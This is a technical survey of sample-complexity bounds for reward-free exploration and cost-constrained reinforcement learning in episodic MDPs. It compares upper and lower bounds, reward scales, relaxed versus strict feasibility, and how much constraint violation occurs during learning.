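# Sample-Complexity Guarantees for Safe Reward-Free Exploration

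## Learning an environment before the reward is known

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by taking actions, observing how its environment changes, and receiving a reward, a number that measures how well it did. In most of the theory, the agent receives rewards from the first step. In reward-free exploration, the agent first explores for a number of episodes to learn how the environment behaves. It is then told the reward and must plan with the data it already has. A sample-complexity guarantee for this problem is a theorem that gives a number of episodes after which the plan is nearly as good as the best possible one, whatever the reward is.

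In many environments, actions can also have unwanted effects. A self-driving car can hit something while it explores, and a cellular network under test can draw too much power. Safe reward-free exploration limits these effects during exploration, in the final plan, or in both. To work out how many extra episodes the limit requires, one first needs to know how many exploration takes without it.

### The model

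The standard model is the episodic Markov decision process (MDP), with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. If the agent takes action a in state s at step h, it earns a reward rₕ(s, a) between 0 and 1, and the next state is s′ with probability Pₕ(s′ | s, a). The agent knows S, A and H but not the probabilities. The transitions are called stationary if these probabilities are the same at every step, and non-stationary if they can change between steps. In the non-stationary case, the agent has to learn H tables of probabilities instead of one, which accounts for some of the differences between published bounds.

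A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state at each step. Its value V^π is the expected total reward of an episode in which the agent follows it, and V⋆ is the highest value any policy achieves. A policy is ε-optimal if its value is within ε of V⋆.

Much of the theory becomes simpler in terms of occupancy measures. The occupancy measure of π gives, for each triple (s, a, h), the probability μ^π(s, a, h) that the agent is in state s and takes action a at step h. At each step these probabilities add up to 1, so over an episode they add up to H. The value of a policy is then a weighted sum:

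V^π = Σ μ^π(s, a, h) · rₕ(s, a), with the sum over all triples.

Ridel and Cohen (2026) point out in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* that each valid occupancy measure corresponds to a policy, found by dividing the probability of each state-action pair by the probability of its state. The valid measures also form a convex set. If the agent tosses a coin at the start of an episode to choose between two policies, the resulting occupancy measure is the average of the two, and some ordinary policy has exactly that measure. Choosing a policy therefore becomes optimisation over a convex set, and a limit on expected cost adds one linear inequality.

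### Explore first, plan later

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin et al., 2020) gave the problem its present form. In the exploration phase, the agent runs K episodes, choosing a policy for each based on what it has seen so far. It records states and actions but no reward. In the planning phase, it can no longer interact with the environment. It receives a reward function, possibly chosen by an adversary, and must return an ε-optimal policy. The sample complexity is the number of episodes K needed to succeed with probability at least 1 − δ.

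The guarantee has to hold for all reward functions at once. If K episodes are enough, the same dataset can be used for any number of rewards, including those chosen after seeing earlier results. Jin and colleagues wanted this because engineers often adjust a reward by trial and error until the agent behaves as they wish, and running a fresh learning algorithm after each adjustment wastes data.

To plan, the agent estimates a model from how often each transition occurred and computes the best policy for that model. This step is routine, but it takes a proof to show that the policy is also good in the real environment. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) gives a sufficient condition, which is that every policy's value in the estimated model is within ε/2 of its true value. The true optimal policy's value in the estimated model is then at most ε/2 below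 its true value. The computed policy has at least as high a value in the estimated model, and its true value is at most ε/2 below that. In the real environment, the computed policy is therefore at most ε worse than the optimal one.

Exploration therefore has a clear target, which is to make the value estimate accurate for every policy and every reward at the same time.

### Why coverage is needed

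A reward-free agent must collect data on everything that some policy could reach with appreciable probability, because it cannot tell which regions are unpromising and skip them, as an agent that knows its reward can. If the data contain no visit to some state, the estimate of what happens there is a placeholder. Kaufmann and colleagues use the uniform distribution over all states. If the reward later turns out to lie just beyond that state, the plan fails.

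Acting at random is not a reliable way to explore. Jin and colleagues note that a random walk can need exponential time to reach a far corner of an environment. Kaufmann and colleagues illustrate this with a toy environment, a chain of 31 states. The agent starts in the middle, each episode lasts 20 steps, and every move goes the wrong way with probability 0.1. Over 48 runs, the random policy did not reach the ends of the chain. Their algorithm directed the agent to less visited states and covered the whole chain, and its estimation error came close to that of an agent allowed to sample any state and action directly.

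Full coverage is also impossible, since there may be states that no policy can reach more than once in a million episodes. Jin and colleagues therefore call a state at a given step significant if at least one policy reaches it with probability above a cutoff, and let the agent neglect the rest. With a cutoff of ε/(2SH²), this neglect adds a total error of at most ε/2, because there are at most S insignificant states at each of H steps, any policy reaches each of them with probability at most the cutoff, and a wrong estimate there changes the value by at most H.

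For the significant states their algorithm proceeds one at a time. For each state and step it invents a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise. It then runs an existing learning algorithm, EULER, on the invented reward, which produces policies that reach the state about as often as possible. After going through all SH combinations, the algorithm collects its real data by drawing at random from the stored policies. The resulting data distribution μ satisfies

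μ^π(s, a, h) / μ(s, a, h) ≤ 2SAH

for every policy π, every action and every significant state. If the best policy for reaching some triple gets there with probability p, the exploration data reach it with probability at least p/(2SAH).

### An ideal exploration policy

It is not obvious that a single distribution can cover everything this well. Ridel and Cohen give a short argument that it can. Consider the occupancy measure μ⋆ that maximises the sum of log μ(s, a, h) over all triples. The logarithm falls without limit as a probability approaches zero, so the maximiser cannot neglect any triple that some policy can reach. (Triples that no policy can reach have to be left out of the sum.)

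Now move a little way from μ⋆ towards the occupancy measure μ^π of any other policy. Because the set of occupancy measures is convex, the new point is also valid, and because μ⋆ is the maximiser, the objective cannot rise. Its rate of change in that direction is the sum of (μ^π − μ⋆)/μ⋆, so this sum is at most zero. The part of it that comes from μ⋆ alone equals the number of triples, SAH. Hence, for every policy π,

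Σ μ^π(s, a, h) / μ⋆(s, a, h) ≤ SAH.

In an environment with 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, SAH is 800. If some policy reaches a triple with probability 0.4, then μ⋆ reaches it with probability at least 0.0005. The inequality is stronger than the one from Jin and colleagues because it limits the sum of all 800 ratios, while theirs limits each ratio separately.

The inequality translates directly into a number of episodes. Suppose the agent runs N episodes with the policy behind μ⋆, so that a triple receives about Nμ⋆ visits. Fix a policy and a reward in advance. The expected value of what follows a triple lies between 0 and H, so the agent estimates it with an error of about H/√(Nμ⋆). The error in the policy's total value is the average of these errors, weighted by how often the policy visits each triple:

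error ≲ H · Σ μ^π / √(Nμ⋆) ≤ H · √(Σ μ^π) · √(Σ μ^π / (Nμ⋆)) ≤ H · √H · √(SAH/N) = √(H⁴SA/N).

The middle step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the last uses the fact that μ^π sums to H. Reaching an error of ε therefore takes about H⁴SA/ε² episodes. Ridel and Cohen's sketch omits the range of the values and arrives at H²SA/ε², which is too small for rewards of up to 1 per step. Their full theorem uses variances instead of worst cases and gives H³SA/ε², up to logarithmic factors, when the reward comes from a moderately sized list fixed in advance.

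Allowing an arbitrary reward multiplies the number of episodes required by another factor of S. With a fixed reward, the estimation errors for the different next states largely cancel. A reward revealed after the agent collects its data may give high value to exactly those next states whose probabilities the agent has overestimated, so the agent must learn each row of S transition probabilities accurately as a whole. The squared error of a whole row is about S times larger, so Ridel and Cohen's theorem for arbitrary rewards requires H³S²A/ε² episodes.

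The agent cannot compute μ⋆ directly, because the set of valid occupancy measures depends on the transition probabilities it is trying to learn. The practical algorithm of Ridel and Cohen therefore uses an approximation. After each episode, it assigns every triple an artificial reward of 1/(c + n), where n is the number of visits to that triple so far and c is a constant, and an online learning procedure uses these rewards to update the policy. Rarely visited triples have higher rewards, so the policy gradually shifts towards them. The average of all the policies then satisfies the same inequality, up to logarithmic factors, on the triples that it visits with probability above roughly ε/(SAH²). Any policy visits the remaining triples with total probability at most about ε/H, so they can change its value by at most about ε.

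Finding this exploration policy takes about S²AH⁴/ε episodes. The number of episodes needed to collect the data grows with 1/ε², so for small ε the search takes fewer episodes than the data collection. For ε above 1/H the search takes more, and Ridel and Cohen acknowledge that their upper bound for arbitrary rewards is looser than the best earlier one.

### State entropy as an alternative

Earlier, in 2018, Hazan and colleagues proposed finding the policy whose distribution over states has maximum entropy, meaning that it spreads its visits as evenly as possible. However, entropy only weakly penalizes neglecting a state. A state visited with probability d contributes −d log d to the entropy, which goes to zero as d does, whereas the sum of logarithms goes to minus infinity.

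Repeating the argument above with entropy in place of the sum of logarithms gives a weaker guarantee. If some policy visits a state with probability p, it follows only that the entropy maximiser visits that state with probability at least S^(−1/p). For 10 states and p = 0.1, this bound is one in ten billion, while the sum of logarithms, taken over states alone, guarantees p/S, or one in a hundred. An entropy maximiser may do far better than its bound in a particular environment, but the optimality condition does not guarantee it.

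Ridel and Cohen dismiss the entropy approach on other grounds. They write that Jin and colleagues showed it to require a number of samples growing with S⁵. Jin and colleagues say that S⁵ is sufficient, that they do not claim it is necessary, and that a sharper analysis may be possible. Their argument, in an appendix, starts from the guarantee of Hazan and colleagues' algorithm, which finds a nearly optimal exploration policy after about S²A/η³ trajectories, where η is the optimisation error and the dependence on the discount factor is omitted. They show that an error of order 1/S is small enough for good coverage, because a policy that neglected some state by more than a factor of 4S could still improve its objective by about 1/S. Setting η = 1/S gives S⁵A.

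The objective in that calculation is also the average logarithm of the visitation probabilities, not the usual entropy. The S⁵ dependence therefore comes from the existing analysis of one algorithm's approximate optimisation, and is not a lower bound on entropy-based exploration.

### How many episodes exploration takes

Jin and colleagues proved that their algorithm needs at most about H⁵S²A/ε² episodes, plus a term of order S⁴AH⁷/ε for the SH separate runs of EULER. They also proved that any algorithm needs at least about H²S²A/ε² episodes. The leading terms of the two bounds match in S, A and ε, so later work focused on the powers of H.

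Kaufmann and colleagues removed the separate runs. Their algorithm, RF-UCRL, maintains for each triple a computable upper bound on the error of any policy under any reward from that point on. The bound has two parts, one for the uncertainty about the present transition, which shrinks as 1/√n with the number n of visits, and one for the largest bound that may follow in the next state. In each episode the agent follows the policy that maximises the bound, and it stops when the bound at the starting state falls to ε/2, the condition that planning needs. RF-UCRL needs about (H⁴SA/ε²)(log(1/δ) + S) episodes, which saves a factor of H, and the agent can determine from its own data when to stop exploring. Constrained algorithms also need bounds of this kind to judge from data whether a policy is safe.

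*Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning* (Ménard, Domingues and colleagues, 2020) saved another factor of H with RF-Express, which needs about (H³SA/ε²)(log(1/δ) + S) episodes. The saving comes from bounding the variance over the whole episode. An episode's total reward lies between 0 and H, so its variance is at most H², and the variances at the individual steps add up to no more than that. Bounding each step separately would allow for a variance of up to H² at each of H steps, or H³ in total.

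This argument was familiar for known rewards, but in the reward-free case the agent cannot compute the variance of a value whose reward it has not seen. Ménard and colleagues replaced the variance with a quantity W that does not depend on the reward, and proved that the error of any policy is at most 3e√W + W. Because the bound takes the square root of W, the terms that make up W shrink as 1/n rather than 1/√n, where n is the number of visits, so the agent moves on sooner from places it has already visited.

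These bounds describe how the number of episodes grows, but they are of little use for planning an experiment. The constant in the RF-Express theorem is 5587e⁶, which is more than two million, and it is multiplied by the square of a logarithm.

For some years, a factor of H separated RF-Express from the lower bound. Ménard and colleagues suspected that the gap existed only because their upper bound covers non-stationary transitions, whereas Jin and colleagues had proved the lower bound with stationary ones. Ridel and Cohen confirmed this in a May 2026 preprint, showing that for non-stationary transitions any reward-free algorithm needs at least on the order of H³S²A/ε² episodes in the worst case, even if it may fail half the time. RF-Express is therefore optimal up to constants and logarithmic factors.

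The lower bound adds three difficulties to a simple problem from Jin and colleagues. In that problem, each action from a single state leads to one of many end states with almost equal probabilities. To plan for every reward on the end states, an agent must learn these probabilities accurately, which takes about SA/ε² episodes.

- Jin and colleagues place about S copies of the block at the bottom of a binary tree and choose the reward so that only one of them matters. The agent does not know which, so it must learn all of them. This adds a factor of S.
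- The agent stays in its end state and collects the reward there for the rest of the episode. Small errors in the probabilities then count about H times over, and the required accuracy tightens from ε to ε/H, which adds a factor of H².
- Ridel and Cohen allow the agent to wait at the start and let the probabilities differ according to when it leaves. The later reward fixes the right moment to leave, so the agent must learn about H versions of everything. This adds the last factor of H.

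The construction also shows how many more episodes are needed when the reward is unknown. Jin and colleagues note that about H²SA/ε² episodes are enough with a known reward and stationary transitions. Exploring for all rewards at once multiplies this number by S.

### Two scales for rewards and costs

Some papers allow a reward of up to 1 at every step, so an episode of H steps can earn up to H. Others cap the total reward for an episode at 1. The same theorem gives a different bound on each scale, so a reader who compares bounds without converting them can mistake a difference in scale for an improvement.

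The conversion is simple where it applies. Divide every reward by H. An episode that could earn H can now earn at most 1, and an error of ε on the new scale corresponds to an error of εH on the old one. Replacing ε with εH in the bound for RF-Express gives

H³S²A/(εH)² = HS²A/ε².

For example, when H = 20, an accuracy of 0.05 on the new scale corresponds to a loss of 1 out of a possible 20 on the old scale, and both forms of the bound give the same number of episodes.

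Zhang, Du and Ji (2020) explain in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* that the converted bound does not cover every reward function whose total is at most 1. The division limits the reward at each step to 1/H, whereas a limit on the total also allows a reward of 1 at a single step and nothing elsewhere, as in a game of Go that ends in a win. The original bound still applies to such rewards, since no single reward exceeds 1, but it is H³S²A/ε², a factor of H² worse than the converted bound. Zhang and colleagues avoid this loss with an algorithm for stationary transitions. It needs about S²A/ε² episodes for any reward with a total of at most 1, and the horizon enters only through logarithms.

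The table gives the leading terms for a fixed δ, without logarithmic factors. The last column assumes that the reward at each step is at most 1/H, except for the result of Zhang and colleagues, which holds whenever the total reward is at most 1.

| Result | Transitions | At most 1 per step | At most 1 per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, upper bound | non-stationary | H⁵S²A/ε² | H³S²A/ε² |
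| Kaufmann and colleagues, upper bound | non-stationary | H⁴S²A/ε² | H²S²A/ε² |
| Ménard and colleagues, upper bound | non-stationary | H³S²A/ε² | HS²A/ε² |
| Ridel and Cohen, lower bound | non-stationary | H³S²A/ε² | HS²A/ε² |
| Zhang and colleagues, upper bound | stationary | H²S²A/ε² | S²A/ε² |
| Jin and colleagues, lower bound | stationary | H²S²A/ε² | S²A/ε² |

Costs, like rewards, are divided by H. With H = 20, a cost limit of 5 per episode becomes 0.25, and every margin below the limit also shrinks by a factor of 20.

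### Limits on cost and margins below them

A cost function c assigns a cost to each state and action at each step, just as a reward function assigns a reward. The theory uses two quite different limits on this function.

An expected-cost constraint requires the average total cost of an episode under a policy to be at most a threshold τ. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) uses this definition, with total costs of at most 1 per episode. The paper introduces the constraint as a limit on the cumulative cost in each episode, but the formal definition limits the expected cost of the policy used in each episode, so the cost of an individual episode may exceed τ. For example, a policy that causes a cost of 1 in one episode out of ten, and no cost otherwise, satisfies the constraint with τ = 0.1.

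A step-wise constraint requires that the agent never visit a state whose cost exceeds the threshold. Low costs at other steps or in other episodes cannot offset a violation. With a threshold of 0.1 per step, the policy in the example fails if its cost of 1 falls on a single step. A step-wise constraint is closer to what most people mean by a safety rule, but expected costs are easier to handle mathematically because they are linear in the occupancy measure. An expected-cost limit may be all the operator wants for something like average power consumption, but it is a poor fit for collisions.

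Two margins describe how much room a constraint leaves.

- **The safety margin Δ** is the threshold minus the lowest expected cost that any policy achieves. It is a property of the environment and the constraint, and the agent need not know its value. If Δ is close to zero, hardly any policy is safe.
- **The baseline margin κ** belongs to a particular policy. Huang and colleagues assume that the agent starts with a baseline policy whose expected cost is at most τ − κ, and that it knows κ. Such a policy might come from an existing rule-based controller or from imitating a human expert.

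κ cannot exceed Δ, because no policy has a lower cost than the minimum. If the threshold is 0.3, the safest policy has a cost of 0.05 and the baseline's cost is known to be at most 0.2, then Δ is 0.25 and κ is 0.1. The agent has more room to experiment when the baseline's cost is well below the threshold, and almost none when the baseline only just meets it, even if much safer policies exist.

### Three different demands

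The phrase "safe exploration" covers guarantees of very different strength, and it is worth asking of any theorem which of the following it provides.

When only the final policy must be safe, the agent may do anything while it explores. After exploration, it receives a reward function and a constraint on cost, and it must return a policy that earns high reward and satisfies the constraint. This setting suits an agent that explores in a simulator, where violating the constraint harms nobody. For data collection, the cost function can be treated as a second reward function, so the coverage argument above applies to it without change.

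Exploring without violation means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policies the agent uses in all episodes satisfy the constraint. Huang and colleagues note that an agent with no prior information cannot guarantee this. Consider two environments with the same known cost function. In the first, action 1 leads to a state with a cost of 1 and action 2 leads to a harmless state. In the second, the actions are reversed. Before the first episode, the agent cannot tell which environment it is in, and any policy it chooses gives at least one action a probability of one half or more. If τ is below one half, that policy violates the constraint in the environment where that action leads to the state with a cost of 1. Each environment has a safe policy, but the agent needs prior information to identify it. In the SWEET framework of Huang and colleagues, the baseline policy provides that information.

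A safety requirement can allow the agent to break the constraint during exploration, provided that the total excess cost grows more slowly than the number of episodes. An agent can meet this requirement without a known safe policy, and SRF-UCRL, the algorithm of Xiong, Du and Huang, does so for step-wise constraints. The total should include only the excess, since otherwise harmless episodes could offset a dangerous one. The guarantee doesn't ensure that any particular episode is safe. If the total excess grows as the square root of the number of episodes, it may be of order 100 after 10,000 episodes, an average of 0.01 per episode, but most of it could occur in the first few hundred, when the agent knows least.

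Under either kind of limit on exploration, safety can conflict with coverage, because coverage requires the agent to go wherever some policy could go, and a limit on cost may forbid those visits. Huang and colleagues also allow the constraint during exploration to differ from the one that the agent receives with the reward. This makes the problem harder, because data collected under the first constraint may provide little information about the policies that the second allows.

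## When only the final policy must be safe

When the cost limit applies only to the final policy, it does not restrict exploration, so the number of episodes needed depends only on how accurately the agent must know its environment. The required accuracy depends mostly on whether the final policy may exceed the limit slightly.

### From a reward-free planner to a constrained one

A reward-free planner accepts one reward function at a time, whereas a constrained problem has a reward and one or more costs. Subtracting a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward gives a single function, but maximising it does not always solve the constrained problem. Suppose that one action has reward 0 and cost 0.2, another has reward 1 and cost 0.4, and the limit on expected cost is 0.3. The best policy takes each action half the time and has an expected reward of 0.5. A planner that maximises reward minus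 λ times cost always takes the second action if λ is below 5 and the first if λ is above 5. At exactly 5 both actions are equally good, so the combined reward does not determine how often to take each.

Miryoosefi and Jin (2021), in *A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, let the weights change from round to round and average the resulting policies. In their model, each state-action pair has a vector r of d quantities, such as several kinds of cost, and V^π is the vector of their expected totals over an episode under policy π. V^π must lie in a convex set C, such as the set defined by limits on expected costs.

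They first look for a policy whose vector is as close to C as possible, a problem known as approachability. The distance from a point V to a convex set can be written as

dist(V, C) = max over θ of [ ⟨θ, V⟩ − max over x in C of ⟨θ, x⟩ ],

where θ ranges over all vectors of length at most 1 and ⟨θ, V⟩ is the weighted sum of the entries of V. For each direction θ, the bracket is the amount by which V lies beyond C in that direction, and the distance is the largest such amount. With θ fixed, the policy that makes the bracket smallest is the one that maximises the reward −⟨θ, r⟩. This is an ordinary planning problem, and a reward-free planner can solve it for every θ with the same data.

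The algorithm has five steps:

1. Run the exploration phase of any reward-free algorithm, for long enough that the planner can return an ε/2-optimal policy for every θ.
2. Give the planner the reward −⟨θ, r⟩ for the current weights θ.
3. Play the policy it returns for one episode and record the totals v̂.
4. Change the weights to θ + η(v̂ − x), where η is a step size and x is the point of C that lies furthest in the direction θ. If the new vector is longer than 1, shrink it to length 1.
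5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for T rounds and return the mixture policy, which picks one of the T policies at random at the start of an episode.

With a single cost limit τ and a reward target g, as long as both weights are positive, step 4 raises the weight on cost by η times the amount by which the episode's cost exceeded τ, and lowers it if the cost was below τ. It raises the weight on reward by η times the shortfall from g. In the example with two actions and g = 0.5, the planner switches between the actions, and over many rounds the average cost approaches 0.3 and the average reward approaches 0.5.

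The proof combines three facts. On average, the weights that gradient ascent produces perform within order H/√T of the best fixed θ chosen in hindsight. The average of the noisy single-episode totals is also within about H/√T of its expected value. The policy that comes closest to C is available in every round, so a nearly optimal response to θ cannot lie beyond C in the direction θ by much more than the smallest achievable distance. About H²/ε² rounds are therefore enough, up to logarithmic factors.

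To maximise reward, the algorithm adds the reward to the vector and runs a binary search over the target reward g. At each stage it tests whether some policy can meet the cost limits and earn at least g, raising g if so and lowering it if not. The test can be wrong only when g is within about 3ε of the best achievable reward, so the final error is of order ε. The search takes about log(H/ε) stages.

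### The number of episodes for the reduction

Almost all the episodes go to exploration. For a tabular environment, one with finitely many states and actions, Miryoosefi and Jin obtain a total of about

min{d, S} · H⁴SA/ε²

episodes, plus a term of order H³S²A/ε. In an environment with 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, with d = 2 and ε = 1, the leading term is 12.8 million without constants and logarithms. The rounds of weight adjustment add about H²/ε², or 400, for each stage of the binary search.

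Here d is the number of constraints. If d is smaller than S, the agent needs accurate estimates only for weighted sums of a few functions, so it doesn't have to learn each full row of transition probabilities. This saving assumes that the functions are fixed before exploration, even though the agent doesn't see them. If someone can choose them after looking at the data, the factor is S, as it is for arbitrary rewards. The bound also assumes that the vector of d quantities has length at most 1 at each step. If each of the d costs can reach 1 by itself, dividing them all by √d restores the assumption, but the accuracy must tighten by the same factor, which multiplies the number of episodes by d.

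An earlier algorithm by Yu and colleagues, designed directly for constrained problems, has a bound with H³ in place of H⁴. Miryoosefi and Jin attribute the difference to a variance-based exploration bonus that they say cannot be adapted to the reward-free setting. However, Ménard and colleagues' RF-Express uses a variance argument without a known reward. Because the reduction accepts any reward-free algorithm, using RF-Express for the first step would give a bound of H³S²A/ε² when the cost functions are known. This is smaller than the published bound whenever d exceeds S/H.

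The reduction also applies to linear environments, where the transition probabilities and costs are linear in a feature vector that describes each state-action pair. The bound is d³H⁶/ε², where d is now the length of the feature vector. It does not depend on the numbers of states and actions, which may be infinite, and it depends only logarithmically on the number of constraints.

### No limit on cost during learning

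The reduction does not limit the costs the agent incurs while gathering data. In the tabular version, the agent follows the policy with the highest uncertainty in every episode, much as in RF-UCRL, regardless of cost. It therefore explores an area where it causes serious damage just as it would any other area with equally few visits, returning until its estimates there are accurate.

Later rounds can also exceed the limit, even though the calculation by then includes the cost. In the example with two actions, about half the rounds use the action with cost 0.4, which is above the limit of 0.3, and only the average over rounds comes close to the limit. Miryoosefi and Jin acknowledge that their approach gives up the regret guarantees that Yu and colleagues have. Regret is the total shortfall of the policies played during learning compared with the best policy.

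The returned policy is a mixture, so its cost meets the limit on average over the random draw, but some of the policies it may draw exceed it. An operator who draws one policy and runs it for a thousand episodes, instead of redrawing each time, may exceed the limit in every episode. Converting the mixture into the single policy with the same occupancy measure avoids this, although individual episodes can still have high cost.

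### Relaxed and strict feasibility

The reduction guarantees a policy within ε of the best reward and within ε of satisfying the constraint. This second allowance is what distinguishes two standards for the final policy:

- **Relaxed feasibility** requires a reward of at least V⋆ − ε and an expected cost of at most τ + ε.
- **Strict feasibility** requires a reward of at least V⋆ − ε and an expected cost of at most τ.

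In both cases V⋆ is the highest reward of any policy whose cost is at most τ, and the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The difference matters because an agent that aims for a slightly lower limit, to allow for its estimation error, gives up some reward. How much it gives up depends on the safety margin, which for a single constraint is the Slater constant, ζ.

Consider a choice between two actions. The safe action has reward 0 and cost τ − ζ. The risky action has reward 1, and its cost is either τ or slightly more, τ + e. The agent does not know which. If it takes the risky action with probability p, its expected cost in the second case is

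(1 − p)(τ − ζ) + p(τ + e) = τ − ζ + p(ζ + e).

This is at most τ only if p ≤ ζ/(ζ + e). In the first case the agent may take the risky action every time and earn 1.

As long as the data are compatible with both cases, the agent must assume the worse one to guarantee strict feasibility, which limits p to ζ/(ζ + e). If the cost is actually τ, the agent loses e/(ζ + e) of reward, or about e/ζ when e is small relative to ζ. A given error in the cost estimate loses more reward when the margin is smaller, because the safe actions that offset the risky action's excess cost are only ζ below the limit.

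Suppose ζ = 0.1 and the agent may lose at most ε = 0.05 of reward. Then e must be at most about εζ = 0.005. The number of samples needed to estimate an average grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so reaching an error of 0.005 takes about 100 times as many samples as reaching an error of 0.05. In general, the factor is 1/ζ².

Relaxed feasibility allows an excess of 0.05, so the agent can take the risky action every time if it knows that e is at most 0.05. It needs to know the cost only to within about ε, regardless of the margin. With ζ = 0.001, strict feasibility would take about a million times as many samples as relaxed feasibility.

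### A lower bound with a simulator

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022) proved in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* that no algorithm can avoid the example's factor of 1/ζ² in the worst case. They assume a generative model, a simulator that the agent can query at any state and action to obtain a random next state. The agent therefore has no exploration problem, and any remaining difficulty comes from estimation and the constraint.

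Their environments have no fixed horizon. A reward received t steps in the future counts γᵗ times its size, where γ is a discount factor below 1. Total rewards can then reach 1/(1 − γ), which plays the role of H. Relaxed feasibility takes about SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) queries, the same as solving the problem without a constraint. Strict feasibility takes about

SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²)

queries, and the lower bound has the same order for discount factors close to 1 and sufficiently small ε.

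The additional factors follow from the reasoning about two actions. If total rewards can reach 1/(1 − γ), giving up a share e/ζ of the reward can lose e/((1 − γ)ζ). To keep this loss below ε, the agent must know the cost to within ε(1 − γ)ζ. Replacing ε with this accuracy in the unconstrained rate multiplies the rate by 1/((1 − γ)²ζ²).

The cost was unknown in the two-action example, but Vaswani and colleagues assume that the agent knows the cost of every state and action, so the uncertainty has to come from the transitions. In their construction, the agent can follow fixed paths to about S states. In each of these states, every action keeps the agent there with some unknown probability, which determines both the total reward and the total cost. One environment is a reference case, and each of the others differs from it in the probability for a single state and action. The agent must find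 out whether its environment differs from the reference case. The difference could be at any of SA state-action pairs, so the agent must query each pair enough times to detect it.

Their algorithm estimates the transition probabilities and then searches for the right weight λ on the constraint. It solves an unconstrained problem at each iteration and returns a mixture of the solutions. It loosens the limit in the estimated model by a fraction of ε for relaxed feasibility, and tightens it by an amount proportional to ε(1 − γ)ζ for strict feasibility. Tightening the limit requires a value for ζ, which the agent can estimate to within a factor of 2 with about SA/((1 − γ)³ζ²) additional queries, fewer than the main calculation takes.

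### The same rates from ordinary episodes

A robot or a car cannot sample an arbitrary state directly and must reach it by acting. Liu, Li and Yang (2026) show in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* that this restriction does not change the rates. For episodes of H steps with non-stationary transitions and rewards of up to 1 per step, they prove that about SAH³/ε² episodes suffice for relaxed feasibility and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) for strict feasibility. The margin ζ can be as large as H. The bounds differ by a factor of (H/ζ)², so with 20 steps and a margin of 2, strict feasibility again takes about 100 times as many episodes.

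The difficult part of the proof is avoiding a second factor of S. For a fixed reward, errors cancel in a way that saves this factor. This relies on planning backwards from the last step, so that the estimated values for later steps do not depend on the samples for the current one. A limit on the cost of the whole episode breaks this independence, because the policy at each step then depends on the estimates for all the other steps. For a fixed λ, however, maximising reward minus λ times cost is an ordinary unconstrained problem. Liu and colleagues restrict λ to a finite grid and show that the errors cancel for all values on the grid simultaneously. They also re-estimate the transitions only when the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled, which limits how many different datasets the proof must consider.

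The relaxed bound matches the known lower bound for problems without constraints. For the strict bound, Liu and colleagues rely on Vaswani and colleagues' lower bound, replace 1/(1 − γ) with H, and argue that a simulator could generate any episode the agent might experience. This argument falls short by a factor of H because Vaswani and colleagues count single transitions, and each episode contains H of them. A requirement of SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) transitions therefore implies only SAH⁴/(ε²ζ²) episodes. Non-stationary transitions would plausibly supply the missing factor, as they do in Ridel and Cohen's lower bound for reward-free exploration, but Liu and colleagues give no construction that shows this. The gap does not affect the dependence on ζ.

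The guarantee of zero violation applies only to the policy the agent returns. During learning, the agent adds a bonus to the reward of rarely visited actions and subtracts a bonus from their cost, so it tends to underestimate danger where it has the least data. Liu and colleagues bound the violation over the learning episodes, but they sum the signed differences between expected cost and the limit and count the total only if it is positive, so episodes under the limit can offset episodes over it.

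Even this net total can be large. For strict feasibility the agent aims at a limit of τ − εζ/(2H). Leaving aside a smaller term for optimisation error, the bound on the net violation after k episodes is then roughly

√(SAH³k) − kεζ/(2H).

The expression peaks a quarter of the way through learning and returns to zero at the end. With 10 states, 4 actions, 20 steps, ε = 1 and ζ = 2, its peak is 1.6 million units of cost, after 32 million episodes. If the limit is 5 per episode, the expression permits the maximum cost of 20 in each of the first 1,400 episodes. The actual violation may be much smaller, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

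Neither the problem definition nor the algorithm includes a known safe policy, although Liu and colleagues, in their discussion of related work, describe the method as assuming one whose true cost is also known, and as keeping the violation constant. The algorithm takes ζ as an input, and the stated bounds on violation contain a term that grows with the square root of the number of episodes. A safe policy with a known cost would help in choosing ζ, since the distance of that cost below the limit is a lower bound on ζ, but the agent never falls back on such a policy. The result therefore belongs with the guarantees for the final policy and does not provide safe exploration.

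### Long-run averages

The two standards also require different numbers of samples when there are no episodes and the agent maximises its average reward per step over an unlimited period. Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, again assume a simulator. They replace the horizon with two quantities, B and H. B is an upper bound on the expected time until the agent settles into states that it keeps revisiting. H, which is not the horizon here, is an upper bound on how much a favourable starting state can add to the total reward or cost beyond the long-run average. Relaxed feasibility takes about SA(B + H)/ε² samples, and strict feasibility takes 1/ζ² times as many.

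The upper bounds depend on an assumption about the variance of every policy's discounted values. The lower bounds confirm the factor of 1/ζ², although the part that contains B applies only to algorithms that query every state and action equally often.

Mixtures of policies are a bigger problem in this setting because the agent draws one policy at the start and follows it forever. The constraint therefore holds only on average over the draw, and an agent that draws an unsafe policy may exceed the limit for as long as it runs.

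The table lists the leading terms without logarithmic factors.

| Result | Data counted | Relaxed feasibility | Strict feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miryoosefi and Jin, tabular | episodes | min{d, S}H⁴SA/ε² | no bound given |
| Vaswani and colleagues | simulator queries | SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) | SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) |
| Liu and colleagues | episodes | SAH³/ε² | SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) |
| Wei and colleagues | simulator queries | SA(B + H)/ε² | SA(B + H)/(ε²ζ²) |

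### When the reward arrives after exploration

Except for the reduction, these results apply only to a fixed reward and cost. The online algorithm of Liu and colleagues uses both to decide where to explore, so its data may be of little use for a different reward. The simulator algorithms sample every state and action equally often, but their guarantees cover only one reward and one constraint. An agent that must be ready for any reward and cost function needs more data, and how much more can be estimated from the arguments above.

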